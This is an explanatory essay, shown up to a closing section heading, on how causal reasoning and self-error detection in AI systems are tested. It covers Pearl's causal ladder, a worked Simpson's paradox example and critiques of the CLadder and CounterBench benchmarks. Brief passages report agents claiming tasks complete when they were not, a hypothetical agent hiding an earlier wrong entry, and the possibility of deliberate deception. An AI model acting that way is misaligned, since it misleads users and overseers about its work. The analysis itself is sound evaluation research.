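# Causal Reasoning and Self-Error Detection in Current AI Systems: How the Gaps Are Tested and What They Show

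## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word of a text and then train further to follow instructions. Some of these models, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Many also run inside software that lets them type commands, open files or browse the web over many steps. A model working this way is called an agent, and the software around it is called a harness. People disagree about whether such systems are already artificial general intelligence, and about what the term means. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term in a practical sense, for systems that could automate most cognitive labour.

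Critics often say that current AI systems reason poorly about cause and effect and fail to notice their own mistakes. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, makes the related complaint that models have no good way to update themselves after a failure, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. Each complaint covers several claims of very different strength, and a test result can refute one without refuting another.

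### Weak, middle and strong forms

| Form | About causes | About errors | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: current systems often fail | They often answer causal questions wrongly | They often leave their own mistakes standing | Error rates close to those of competent people, on new and varied problems |
| Middle: current systems lack the ability | Their right answers come from recall or surface patterns | Their corrections come from luck or outside help | Success that recall, surface patterns, luck and outside help cannot explain, even in a narrow range of tasks |
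| Strong: systems of this kind cannot acquire the ability | No training of the present sort will produce it | The same | One system of the same kind that acquires it |

The weak form is a claim about rates, and it is easy to support. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six frontier models on open-ended what-if questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but all six fell well short of a perfect score. On errors, AISI observes that systems often appear confidently wrong. But it cautions that a model with some grasp of what it does not know could behave the same way, either because training rewarded confident claims or because the model is being deliberately deceptive. Evidence for the weak form therefore gives little support to the middle one.

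To establish the middle form, a critic has to show that a model lacks the means to recognise its own errors, and failure under one set of conditions does not show that. In an experiment reported in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), researchers took a wrong claim from an agent's own recorded thoughts on school-level mathematics problems and presented the identical text as something that a user, a tool or a stored memory had supplied. The claim was rarely rejected explicitly when it was labelled as the agent's own thought, but often was under the other labels. A model that rejects the claim under one label has the means to recognise that it is wrong, which counts against the middle form for problems of this type. The result does not count against the weak form, because in ordinary use an agent's errors appear as its own thoughts.

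Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the modern mathematics of causation, made the strong form of the causal claim in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He argued that a system which only fits patterns in observed data cannot work out the effects of actions, however much data it has, and so cannot be the basis of human-level AI. The premise is a mathematical result, and the treatment example below shows why it holds. It is less clear whether it applies to language models, because their training text includes reports of experiments as well as passive observations. Even *Causal Parrots* (2023), a sceptical paper, accepts that models read causal facts that other people have already worked out, but argues that they merely repeat them.

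*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) provides more direct evidence on the strong form. Agents trained only to imitate recorded expert behaviour could later discover and use causal links absent from their training data, if they could intervene at test time. Language models could also generalise strategies for experimenting from a few worked examples in the prompt. Even these modest successes are enough to counter the strong form, because it is a claim of impossibility. They reveal little about how well current systems reason, since the environments were controlled and the language models date from 2023.

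For error detection, the comparable evidence comes from training. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on demonstrations in which a stronger model checked and repaired the weaker model's work. After training, the models completed 10 to 17 percentage points more command-line tasks on the first attempt. This measures overall success and only indirectly error detection, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that models can't be trained to check their work.

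Anyone who holds the strong form has to say in advance what "of this kind" means. It could mean a next-word predictor, the same network after further training by trial and error, or that network with a command line attached, and the evidence differs for each. If defenders of the claim can reclassify any system that succeeds as another kind, no result could count against it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

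Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what goes with what, such as how often patients who take a drug recover. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if we act, such as how many patients would recover if we gave the drug to everybody. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. An answer at a higher level can settle questions below it, but settling a higher-level question with lower-level data requires further assumptions.

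The notation distinguishes the levels. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where we observe x, while P(y | do(x)) is its probability when we intervene to make x hold. The two can differ greatly. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather increases both. Closing the ice cream shops would not change the crime rate.

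A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, shows the difference. In the ice cream case, one arrow runs from temperature to sales and another from temperature to crime. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. To represent an intervention on sales, one deletes every arrow that points into sales, because temperature no longer determines sales. Then nothing in the graph connects sales with crime.

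### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and half of the cases are severe. Doctors give a treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The records then look like this.

| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All cases | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

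Mild and severe cases both do better with the treatment, even though it looks harmful in the bottom row. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because severity, a confounder, makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely, so the treated group consists mostly of severe cases.

To find the effect of the treatment, delete the arrow from severity to treatment, as in the ice cream case, and ask which quantities survive the deletion. The share of severe cases in the population does, because treating people does not change how ill they were on arrival. So does the recovery rate within each cell of the table. What changes is the mix of cases in each group, which no longer depends on who received treatment. That gives the adjustment formula, in which z stands for severity:

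$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The raw comparison uses the same expression but replaces P(z) with P(z | x), the share of severe cases among those who received x. For the treated group, the raw figure is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 58%. With the population's half-and-half mix, it becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. For the untreated group, the raw figure of 72% becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60%. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

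The same table could also come from a different study, in which doctors assign the treatment by coin toss and the two rows group patients by their blood pressure at the end of the study, normal in the upper row and high in the lower. Here the treatment raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure hinders recovery. The bottom row, which combines all patients, correctly shows that the treatment does harm, because comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would hold fixed one of the ways the treatment affects recovery. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, uses a similar contrast to show that identical data can call for opposite decisions. Adding more patients would not show which explanation is true, since both predict the same table at any sample size.

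Pearl's strong claim rests on the fact that the two stories are distinguished by their graphs, which come from outside the table. Given a graph, the back-door criterion states which variables to adjust for. None of them can be an effect of the treatment, and together they must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Severity meets this criterion, but final blood pressure does not.

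Causal analysts first show that the available data and stated assumptions are enough to determine the effect (identification), then compute its size (estimation). The 70% and 60% above rest on the assumption that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. If richer patients received treatment more often and also recovered more often for other reasons, both figures would be wrong, and Pearl notes that for a graph of this shape, no pattern in the data could reveal the error. A model that reports 70% against 60% without mentioning this assumption has done the estimation but skipped part of the identification.

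Counterfactual questions require still more information. One example is whether a severe patient from the original story, who was treated and did not recover, would have recovered without the treatment. Of 100 severe patients, 50 recover if treated and 40 if untreated. If those 40 are all among the 50 who also recover with treatment, he would not have recovered without it, but if they are all among the 50 who don't, there is an 80% chance that he would have. Even a perfect randomised trial cannot distinguish these cases, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. That requires some knowledge of the mechanism. For example, if we know that the treatment never harms anyone, we can conclude that he would not have recovered without it.

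Tests of language models do not always separate intervention questions from counterfactual ones. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that earlier tests left out the step of inferring hidden conditions from what happened, which turns a counterfactual question into an intervention question. With that step restored, reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on intervention questions about computer code but scored below half on counterfactual ones. A single score for "causal reasoning" would have hidden this gap. Newer models may do better.

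### Causal knowledge and causal reasoning

A model can answer that smoking causes cancer by recalling a statement that appears in thousands of documents. This shows causal knowledge, whereas causal reasoning means working out an effect from the evidence given, as in the treatment example, where the reader has to derive the answer from the table and the story. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that early tests of everyday causation mixed causal knowledge with causal reasoning.

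One remedy is to ask questions that memory can't answer or that it answers wrongly. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) used stories whose causal relations could contradict common sense, and the models of that time struggled with them. The treatment example can be changed in the same way. A model may answer that a treatment called "aspirin" helps because aspirin usually does, but recall no longer produces the right answer if the treatment has an invented name, or if it is a well-known remedy paired with numbers that make it harmful. Asking about one person has a similar effect. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) distinguishes the general fact that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from the question of whether smoking caused a specific patient's cancer, which no textbook settles.

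However, removing knowledge altogether also removes part of the task. To draw the arrow from severity to treatment, one has to know that doctors consider severity before they prescribe. A test that supplies the graph and asks for the number measures only the reasoning that comes after this step. Wrong answers may also reflect bad arithmetic rather than bad causal reasoning, as *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* warns about questions that require probability calculations.

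### Four steps in dealing with one's own error

Self-error detection means that a system detects that something it produced is wrong. Detection is the first of four steps, followed by locating the error, repairing it and disclosing it to whoever relies on the work. Each step can fail while the others succeed.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent for a script that adds up March's takings from a spreadsheet. Sales come to £1,000 and refunds to £40, so the right total is £960. The spreadsheet shows refunds in brackets, the accounting notation for negative numbers, but the script strips the brackets, adds the refunds to the sales and prints £1,040.

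- **Detection** fails if the agent sees that the script ran without crashing and stops there.
- **Location** fails if the agent compares £1,040 with the bank's £960, realises that something is off, and goes looking for duplicate rows.
- **Repair** fails if the agent finds the line that handles brackets and rewrites it to skip bracketed entries. The script now prints £1,000.
- **Disclosure** fails if the agent reaches £960 but never mentions that it entered £1,040 in the shopkeeper's accounts an hour earlier.

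A report can also overclaim, for example if the agent writes that it checked February as well but its own record shows no such check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents, studied by Shapira and colleagues, that reported tasks as complete while the state of the system showed otherwise. False reports like these can have more than one cause. The agent may never have looked at the system, which is a failure to detect the problem, or it may have seen the failure and reported success anyway, which is a failure to disclose it. The final message is the same in both cases, so only the record of the agent's steps can distinguish them.

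Measurements confirm that checking for errors, detecting them and repairing them do not always occur together. Luo and colleagues followed ten coding agents from their first complete solution onwards. The agents almost always checked their work, but they detected only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected, so they caught and fixed about 30% of wrong solutions. Repair can also happen with no sign of detection. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 1,403 errors by agents operating computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without outside assistance, and in 172 of those cases the record contains no sign that they recognised the error. In some of the 172, the agent may have recognised the error without leaving a trace, while in others it probably got past the problem by chance as it continued the task.

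Psychologists would call much of this metacognition, which *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides into monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. Detecting and locating an error are monitoring, while repairing it or abandoning a method that keeps failing is control. Stated confidence is also part of monitoring. It can be assessed by how closely it matches the actual rate of being right (calibration) or by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). A system can be good at monitoring and bad at control, so the two need separate evidence.

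### Three comparisons

General intelligence is modelled on human beings, so a failure that people share is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. People share many of these failures. Pearl describes a persistent human tendency to read causes into statistical associations, and Liu and colleagues note that weak students often overestimate their own abilities. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. By Pearl's account, statisticians wrote about reversals like the one above for most of a century but rarely explained them in causal terms. Yet he thinks the layman's surprise at the reversal is sound causal intuition, since no drug can harm both men and women and still benefit the population as a whole. A formal exam may therefore rank the same people, and the same models, quite differently from a test of everyday judgement.

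A test score means little without a simple baseline, the score of a method that has no causal understanding. On CLadder, a widely used generator of yes/no causal questions, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees, on superficial features of the question text. It reached 87%, roughly as good as current language models. The test evidently contains shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict the right answer without causal reasoning. A given language model may not use them, but a score of 87% on this test is not by itself evidence of causal reasoning. Tests of repair also need a baseline, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), simply rerunning flagged tasks from a checkpoint rescued 16% of them, so only rescues beyond that rate count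 as evidence that a repair method works.

**Between a bare model and a model with tools.** A model that gets the arithmetic wrong in the treatment example may get it right once it can run code. Tools can also help a model detect its own errors. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start, but the script mistakenly uses the address and port "db:5432" as the database's name. The agent runs the script, gets an error that no such database exists, then corrects the script and tests it again. The model initiated the test and interpreted the result, but the error message came from outside the model and would not have been available without a command line.

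For someone deciding whether to rely on a product, the relevant test covers the model together with its tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that metacognition may arise in the system as a whole, with separate checks doing what habit does for people. The strong form of the claim is harder to judge from tests of the whole system, because the added software (the harness) might be responsible for a success. A harness can also keep a model from using an ability it has. In the relabelling experiment, the model was able to reject the wrong claim, but the label "own thought" kept it from doing so.

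## Testing causal reasoning with generated questions

In the simplest causal tests, researchers give a model with no tools a short written problem and mark its answer. They turned to these tests partly because of a dispute that began in 2023. Kıcıman and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, presented language models as a new frontier for the study of causality. *Causal Parrots* countered that the models only recite causal facts from their training text.

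The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model could be an excellent store of knowledge about the world and still be a parrot. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) observed in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* that work like that of Kıcıman's group treats a model as such a store. Familiar questions could not show whether a model can also reach a causal conclusion that nobody has written down.

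Generated questions are meant to test causal reasoning rather than memory. A program picks a causal graph, calculates the right answer from it and writes the problem out in English. Because the program can produce new problems at will, a model is unlikely to have memorised any particular one.

### How the generators work

CLadder, published in 2023, generates ten types of yes/no question at the levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. For each question, it samples a type, a graph and a set of probabilities, then uses templates to turn these into a short story. Some of its published test sets use nonsense words as variable names, and others contradict common sense, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help.

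A question in this style might read, "Imagine a world with no causes other than those mentioned. Watering affects root growth, and root growth affects flowering. Forty percent of unwatered plants flower, and sixty percent of watered plants do. Does watering a plant make it more likely to flower?"

Corr2Cause, a test that Jin and colleagues built, asks models to reason from correlations back to causes. Its questions state which variables correlate but give no numbers. Suppose a closed system contains only A, B and C. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Only one graph fits, with arrows from A and B into C, so the conclusion "A directly causes C" is valid.

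Now suppose instead that all three correlate, but A and B become independent once we hold C fixed. Three graphs fit these facts:

- A causes C, which causes B.
- B causes C, which causes A.
- C causes both A and B.

"A directly causes C" is true in only one of these graphs, so the conclusion is invalid. The Corr2Cause program applies this rule to every graph of two to six variables. It groups the graphs that imply the same correlations and counts a conclusion as valid only if it holds in every graph in the group. This produced more than 200,000 questions.

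### From near chance to above 90%

The early results were poor. About 85% of the conclusions in the Corr2Cause test set are invalid, so a program that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 65% of the time. Because of this imbalance, Jin and colleagues relied on the F1 score, which combines the share of "valid" verdicts that are correct with the share of valid conclusions that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, against 20.4 for coin-tossing. The best of the seventeen models, a small, older one called BART, scored 33.4.

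RoBERTa-Large, another small language model, reached an F1 of 94.7 after fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task). When Jin and colleagues reworded the conclusions without changing their meaning, its score fell to 55.5. When they kept the wording but renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X, it fell to 67.9. The model had learned to rely a good deal on how the questions looked. The study dates from 2023 and some of its models are older, so these results matter now mainly as a warning that a model can score high after training and still fail when the same questions are presented differently.

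*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 64% on CLadder in 2023. Scores have risen steeply since. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 fresh questions with CLadder's own code and tested models of different ages on them. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, GPT-4 71.0% and GPT-5.2 76.3%. GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% when it could reason at a medium setting before answering. At the same setting, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4%.

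Taken at face value, this would refute the middle form of the critics' claim for problems of this type, because the models are answering new questions that require calculation, many of them about interventions or counterfactuals.

### The case for shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues dispute that reading. Fresh questions rule out memorised answers, but all questions from one generator share patterns that a model can learn from old examples. Generating more questions does not remove this form of contamination.

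They found one such pattern in questions about the average effect of a treatment. The text gives the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it, and asks whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. One can answer nearly all of these questions by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text contains seven probabilities. A similar rule works for questions about the effect on those who received the treatment.

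The random forest described earlier scored 87% overall using such patterns, with no inputs that described the graph. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, some products of these, and the presence of phrases such as "more likely". The products are not purely superficial, because multiplying two of the stated probabilities is a step in the correct calculation for some types of question.

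Language models can pick up the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions before training, above 80% after training on 2,000 published examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The largest model has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but all four improved at roughly the same rate, which suggests that they were learning something simple. The training corrected only the final yes or no, so it never showed the models how to work out an answer.

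It is plausible but uncertain that commercial models have had similar exposure. Their developers do not publish the training data, but CLadder's creators released 41,748 sample questions, which other people have copied into many public repositories. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being prompted to.

The rest of their evidence comes from deleting parts of the questions. Each question opens with background conditions and a description of the graph. When they deleted either or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate. They argue that accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points higher.

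They also deleted single tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads, and ran each altered question 100 times on GPT-5.2. On one question the model was always right, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question it was right 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to almost 100%.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that exposure to CLadder and superficial pattern learning are much more likely than causal reasoning to explain the high scores. The shortcuts clearly exist, but the deletions are weaker evidence than they first appear about whether current models depend on these shortcuts.

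### One question with and without its graph

Take the watering question again. According to its graph, nothing influences whether a plant gets water, so there is no confounder and the observed rates equal the rates under intervention:

$$P(\text{flowers} \mid do(\text{water})) = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{flowers} \mid do(\text{no water})) = 0.4$$

Watering raises the chance of flowering by 20 points, and the answer is yes.

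If the question leaves out the graph and the assurance that no other causes exist, the effect of watering is no longer identified. Perhaps the gardener waters only the sunniest bed, where the plants would flower anyway, and watering might do nothing or even do harm. The strictly correct answer is therefore that nobody can tell what effect watering has.

But CLadder accepts only yes or no. A sensible reader would assume that the question mentions everything relevant, treat the comparison as free of confounding, and answer yes. A model that merely compares two numbers would also answer yes. Deleting the assumption changes neither answer, so a drop of a few points cannot show which of the two a model resembles. It does show that the models don't guess at random whenever an assumption is missing, as a strict formalist would, but few competent people would do that either.

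About a quarter of the 9,866 questions ask about overall probabilities or correlations. These are questions of association, which one can generally answer without the graph, by doing arithmetic on the numbers given.

Deleting the graph from a question would reveal more if the answer depended on the graph. It does for the treatment table in the worked example, where the treatment helps if the rows show severity and harms if they show final blood pressure. A tester could give a model both versions with identical numbers. Any fixed rule for comparing the numbers would give the same answer to both and get one wrong, while a model that uses the graph can get both right. Without the graph and the story, the two versions are identical, so no method can average more than 50% across the pair.

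The two-probability rule would also fail with different numbers. Suppose a treatment lowers recovery from 80% to 75% in mild cases but raises it from 40% to 60% in severe ones, and half the cases are severe. Judging by the first two numbers, the treatment seems harmful. But the adjustment formula gives recovery rates of 67.5% with treatment and 60% without, so the treatment helps overall. CLadder seems to produce few questions like this. Clarke and colleagues found that its story files fix the direction of each causal effect in advance, which is probably why the first two numbers are enough even when the text contains seven.

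The expected score of 50% on questions with missing numbers is also too low. Imagine that a question asks whether the second of two probabilities is higher than the first, and that the first is missing. If the second is 0.9, "yes" is a good bet. More generally, someone who sees only the second number, p, can answer yes when it exceeds one half and no otherwise. If both numbers were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, this guesser would be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and the average over all values of p is

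$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\,1-p)\,dp = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

So the guesser would score 75%. CLadder does not draw its numbers this way, so the figure is only an illustration, but it makes scores of 61% to 71% on incomplete questions less surprising. Even with every number removed, a solver can sometimes get the answer from the graph alone by sound causal reasoning, because in some graphs the supposed cause cannot affect the outcome. In others, everyday knowledge suggests the likely direction of the effect.

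A model's behaviour on a broken question is poor evidence of its behaviour on an intact one, because a model that guesses when information is missing may still do the calculation when the question is complete.

The single-token results are more damaging, since a competent reader would not change an answer because "hard-working" had become "working". However, they seem to concern GPT-5.2 without reasoning, because Clarke and colleagues use the plain model name for that mode elsewhere. GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of such questions right without reasoning and 99.1% with medium reasoning. The higher score leaves little room for collapses like these, so the brittleness, though real, may occur only without reasoning.

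### Do the patterns explain the scores?

Comparing models with the random forest on each type of question is a better test of the shortcut explanation. If current models rely on the same patterns, they should do well and badly on the same types as the forest. Clarke and colleagues publish the figures for this comparison, and four types are especially informative. OLMo-3.1-32B is one of the open models that had probably never seen CLadder, and its scores here are from before fine-tuning.

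| Accuracy (%) | Random forest | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 94.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2 | 51.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
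| All ten types | 86.8 | 63.9 | 84.4 | 93.5 | 94.7 |

The average-treatment questions partly support Clarke and colleagues. High scores on these questions are weak evidence of causal reasoning, because a model can answer them by comparing two numbers. But OLMo scored 97.3% without any known exposure to the question generator. Language models evidently compare the two numbers by default, so success on these questions is not a sign of contamination.

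Collider-bias questions concern two variables with a common effect, called a collider. Selecting cases by that effect can make the two variables correlate even though neither influences the other. In CLadder, the right answer is always no if the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether one does not. This wording pattern is the easiest in the test to learn, and the forest learned it perfectly. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 69.7%, its worst result on any question type, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 58.6%. If the models had thoroughly learned the generator's patterns, they should have found these questions the easiest.

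Deterministic counterfactual questions are about what would have happened under fixed rules, without probabilities. The forest scored at chance on these questions, so none of its surface features helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% with reasoning and 72.2% without. A memorised pattern should work nearly as well without written reasoning, so the 21-point gap better fits a model that works out the answer step by step. The forest also did badly on back-door questions, which cover how to analyse the data and so test identification directly. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on them, but there are only 74, and the forest's score has a margin of error of about 11 points.

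Two other findings also suggest that simple shortcuts don't explain the results. CLadder's "hard" question set reverses the usual directions of its causal effects, so a model that had merely linked each story with an answer would do badly on either the easy or the hard set. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard one. An earlier survey of benchmarks, which Clarke and colleagues cite, ranked CLadder among those least open to such shortcuts.

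Subtler patterns that a large model can use but a forest cannot may still explain some of these scores. Clarke and colleagues are right that nobody should infer causal reasoning from the overall CLadder figure. Their stronger conclusion, that pattern learning is the most likely explanation, applies better to models that answer immediately than to models that reason first.

### The trouble with CounterBench

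Clarke and colleagues also tested for the same ability with the benchmark that Chen, Singh and colleagues created in *CounterBench* to assess counterfactual reasoning by formal rules. Its questions, about 1,200 in total, span several levels of difficulty and use abstract variable names. The commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Clarke and colleagues take this as confirmation that success on CLadder does not generalise.

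The prompt alone is unlikely to explain the result. It asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, which could easily hurt the accuracy of a model that has no chance to reason first. But a limit on the length of the final answer would not normally stop a model from reasoning beforehand, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1% when they were also run with medium reasoning.

The uniformity of the CounterBench scores is suspicious in itself, because hard questions usually separate weak models from strong ones at least a little. Accuracy on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the type closest to CounterBench, climbs from 52% for GPT-3.5 to 93% or 94% for the newest models with reasoning, while accuracy on CounterBench shows no trend.

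The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, well above every commercial model. Clarke and colleagues say that it "transfers" to the new test but do not say what they trained it on. If they trained it on CLadder, the result is puzzling, because the same kind of forest scored only 48.6% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. If they trained it on CounterBench questions, the score does not show transfer. Either way, CounterBench has surface patterns that predict its answers, the same fault that made CLadder unreliable.

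Several explanations could fit these results. The answer key might contain systematic errors, which a forest could learn but which would cause a sound reasoner to be marked wrong. The scoring software might have misread the replies. Or the models might be giving nearly the same answer to every question, which would produce a score of about 50% on a balanced test. Ambiguous questions could cause this. Suppose that A causes B, B causes C, and all three occurred, and the question is whether C would have occurred without A. The answer is no if A is the only cause of B and B is the only cause of C, but a cautious reader might object that C could have had another cause. A model that consistently took the cautious view would give the same answer to many questions, including those where the key has a different answer.

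When CounterBench first appeared, most models scored near chance on it, but a procedure that led them through repeated reasoning and backtracking raised their scores considerably. This improvement is evidence that the answer key isn't worthless, since careful reasoning would hardly help if the key bore no relation to the truth. It also makes the result for GPT-5.6 Sol even stranger, because that model reasons at length without special guidance.

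Three checks would do much to settle this. Someone could use a program to solve a sample of the questions from their stated rules and compare the results with the answer key, count how often each model answered yes, and read the written reasoning behind some of the wrong answers. Until then, the CounterBench figures are weak evidence that current models lack counterfactual reasoning.

### Rung collapse

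A more specific criticism is that models answer questions about intervention as if they were questions about association. Chang and Geng call this "rung collapse", after the picture of Pearl's three levels as rungs of a ladder. In the treatment example, a model would make this mistake if it were asked what treating everyone would achieve and replied with the raw recovery rates of 58% and 72%.

CausalT5K tests for this mistake with scenarios built so that association suggests the wrong answer, which means a model cannot answer correctly by relying on it. On 1,360 scenarios, Chang and Geng report collapse in 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.7% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Collapse still occurs but is now uncommon on this set, and none of these models is among the latest.

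These figures are close to plain error rates. GPT-5.2 answered 96.3% of cases correctly, and the remaining 3.7% is its collapse rate. Counting every wrong answer as collapse is reasonable only if the scenario permits no other mistake and the answer key is correct.

One published example, the claim that printing money to pay war reparations caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, casts doubt on the answer key. All six models agreed with the claim and described the mechanism accurately. The keyed answer is no, because nobody can compare Germany with a Germany that chose another policy. By that standard, hardly any claim about the causes of a historical event could be accepted, and many historians would agree with the models.

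Chang and Geng also used language models as judges to look for collapse in written reasoning, which is a more direct measure of collapse. But the rate depended heavily on the judge. During repeated rounds of criticism, one judge flagged collapse in 60% to 95% of rounds and a cheaper one in 5% to 25%. A collapse rate measured this way means little unless the judge is named and its judgments are checked against those of human readers.

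Their most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 corrected 77.6% of its errors when given a critique that pointed out neglected confounders and similar faults, but only 24.5% when asked just "Are you sure?" The critique was a generous hint, because it drew on the benchmark's own explanations and told the model that it had been wrong. In a later comparison on a larger set, a critique of equal length with no causal vocabulary worked about as well for GPT-5.2 as the causal one (74.5% against 69.9%, a difference that could be chance). The causal wording had a small advantage for GPT-4 Turbo.

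This counts against the middle form of the claim, at least for GPT-5.2. If a model reaches the right answer after a prompt that asks it to look again without using causal vocabulary, it could probably make the distinction all along but failed to apply it the first time. That ability does little to help a user who doesn't know the first answer was wrong.

### What training on causal tasks achieves

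Chang and Geng give a theoretical reason to expect such lapses. When causal reasoning and mere association lead to the same answer, training that rewards only correct answers cannot favour causal reasoning, so a model may learn association if that is easier. They present this as a basic limit of such training, but it applies only to questions where the two methods agree. On questions like the reversed treatment example, association gives the wrong answer, so the reward discourages it. Whether such training favours causal reasoning therefore depends heavily on which questions it uses.

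Results from training so far are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Junqi Chen, Sirui Chen and Lu, 2026) reports large gains from fine-tuning models on artificial causal problems. Clarke and colleagues compare these gains with their own from CLadder and note that the 2026 study did not investigate whether the models had learned to reason or to use shortcuts. RoBERTa's score fell from 94.7 to 55.5 after a change of wording, which shows why that check is needed. However, RoBERTa is a small model that predates written reasoning, so it is not a good guide to what current models would learn.

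After fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on CounterBench, up from about 50%. This is some evidence that what they learned applies beyond CLadder. They may have learned some causal reasoning, or they may have learned patterns of phrasing that the two tests share. The shared phrasing is enough to explain the improvement, since a random forest scored even higher with no graph to reason from.

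### A better procedure

A more reliable test would begin with a question generator that its authors keep private. Clarke and colleagues recommend withholding both the program and its output, so that models cannot learn its patterns from examples. But every question sent to a commercial model passes through its developer's computers, so the authors would need to change the templates and stories regularly or obtain a guarantee that the developer will not train on the questions.

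They would then train a simple model, such as a random forest, on a sample of the questions and report its score beside those of the language models. The scores should be compared separately for each type of question, because the forest's overall score of 87% on CLadder combines a perfect result on one type with a result no better than guessing on another. Only questions of the second type are of much use for testing reasoning.

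When the test deletes part of a question, it should allow a third answer, "cannot be determined". A model that reasons from the graph should choose this answer when the missing graph is needed to answer the question, whereas a model that compares numbers has no reason to. The test should also include pairs of questions with identical numbers but different graphs, and give credit only when a model gets both right. When a deletion forces the model to guess, the fair baseline is the score of a simple model trained on the same incomplete questions.

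Finally, the models should face a second test by different authors, with reasoning switched on and room to explain their answers. As with the first test, the answer key should be verified by an independent calculation, and a random forest trained on either test should do no better than chance on the second. CounterBench does not meet that standard. *The Illusion of What If* offers a different kind of second test, with open-ended questions that can't be answered by guessing yes or no. GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 out of 100 on it, and models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on the others. That score is not on the same scale as GPT-5.5's 94.7% on CLadder. The two tests also differ in subject matter, answer length and marking method, so a low score on the open-ended questions could have causes other than weak causal reasoning. To isolate the reasoning, a second test should keep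 the formal structure of the first and change only the wording, the stories and the program that generates them.

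## Testing causal reasoning on real texts and real data

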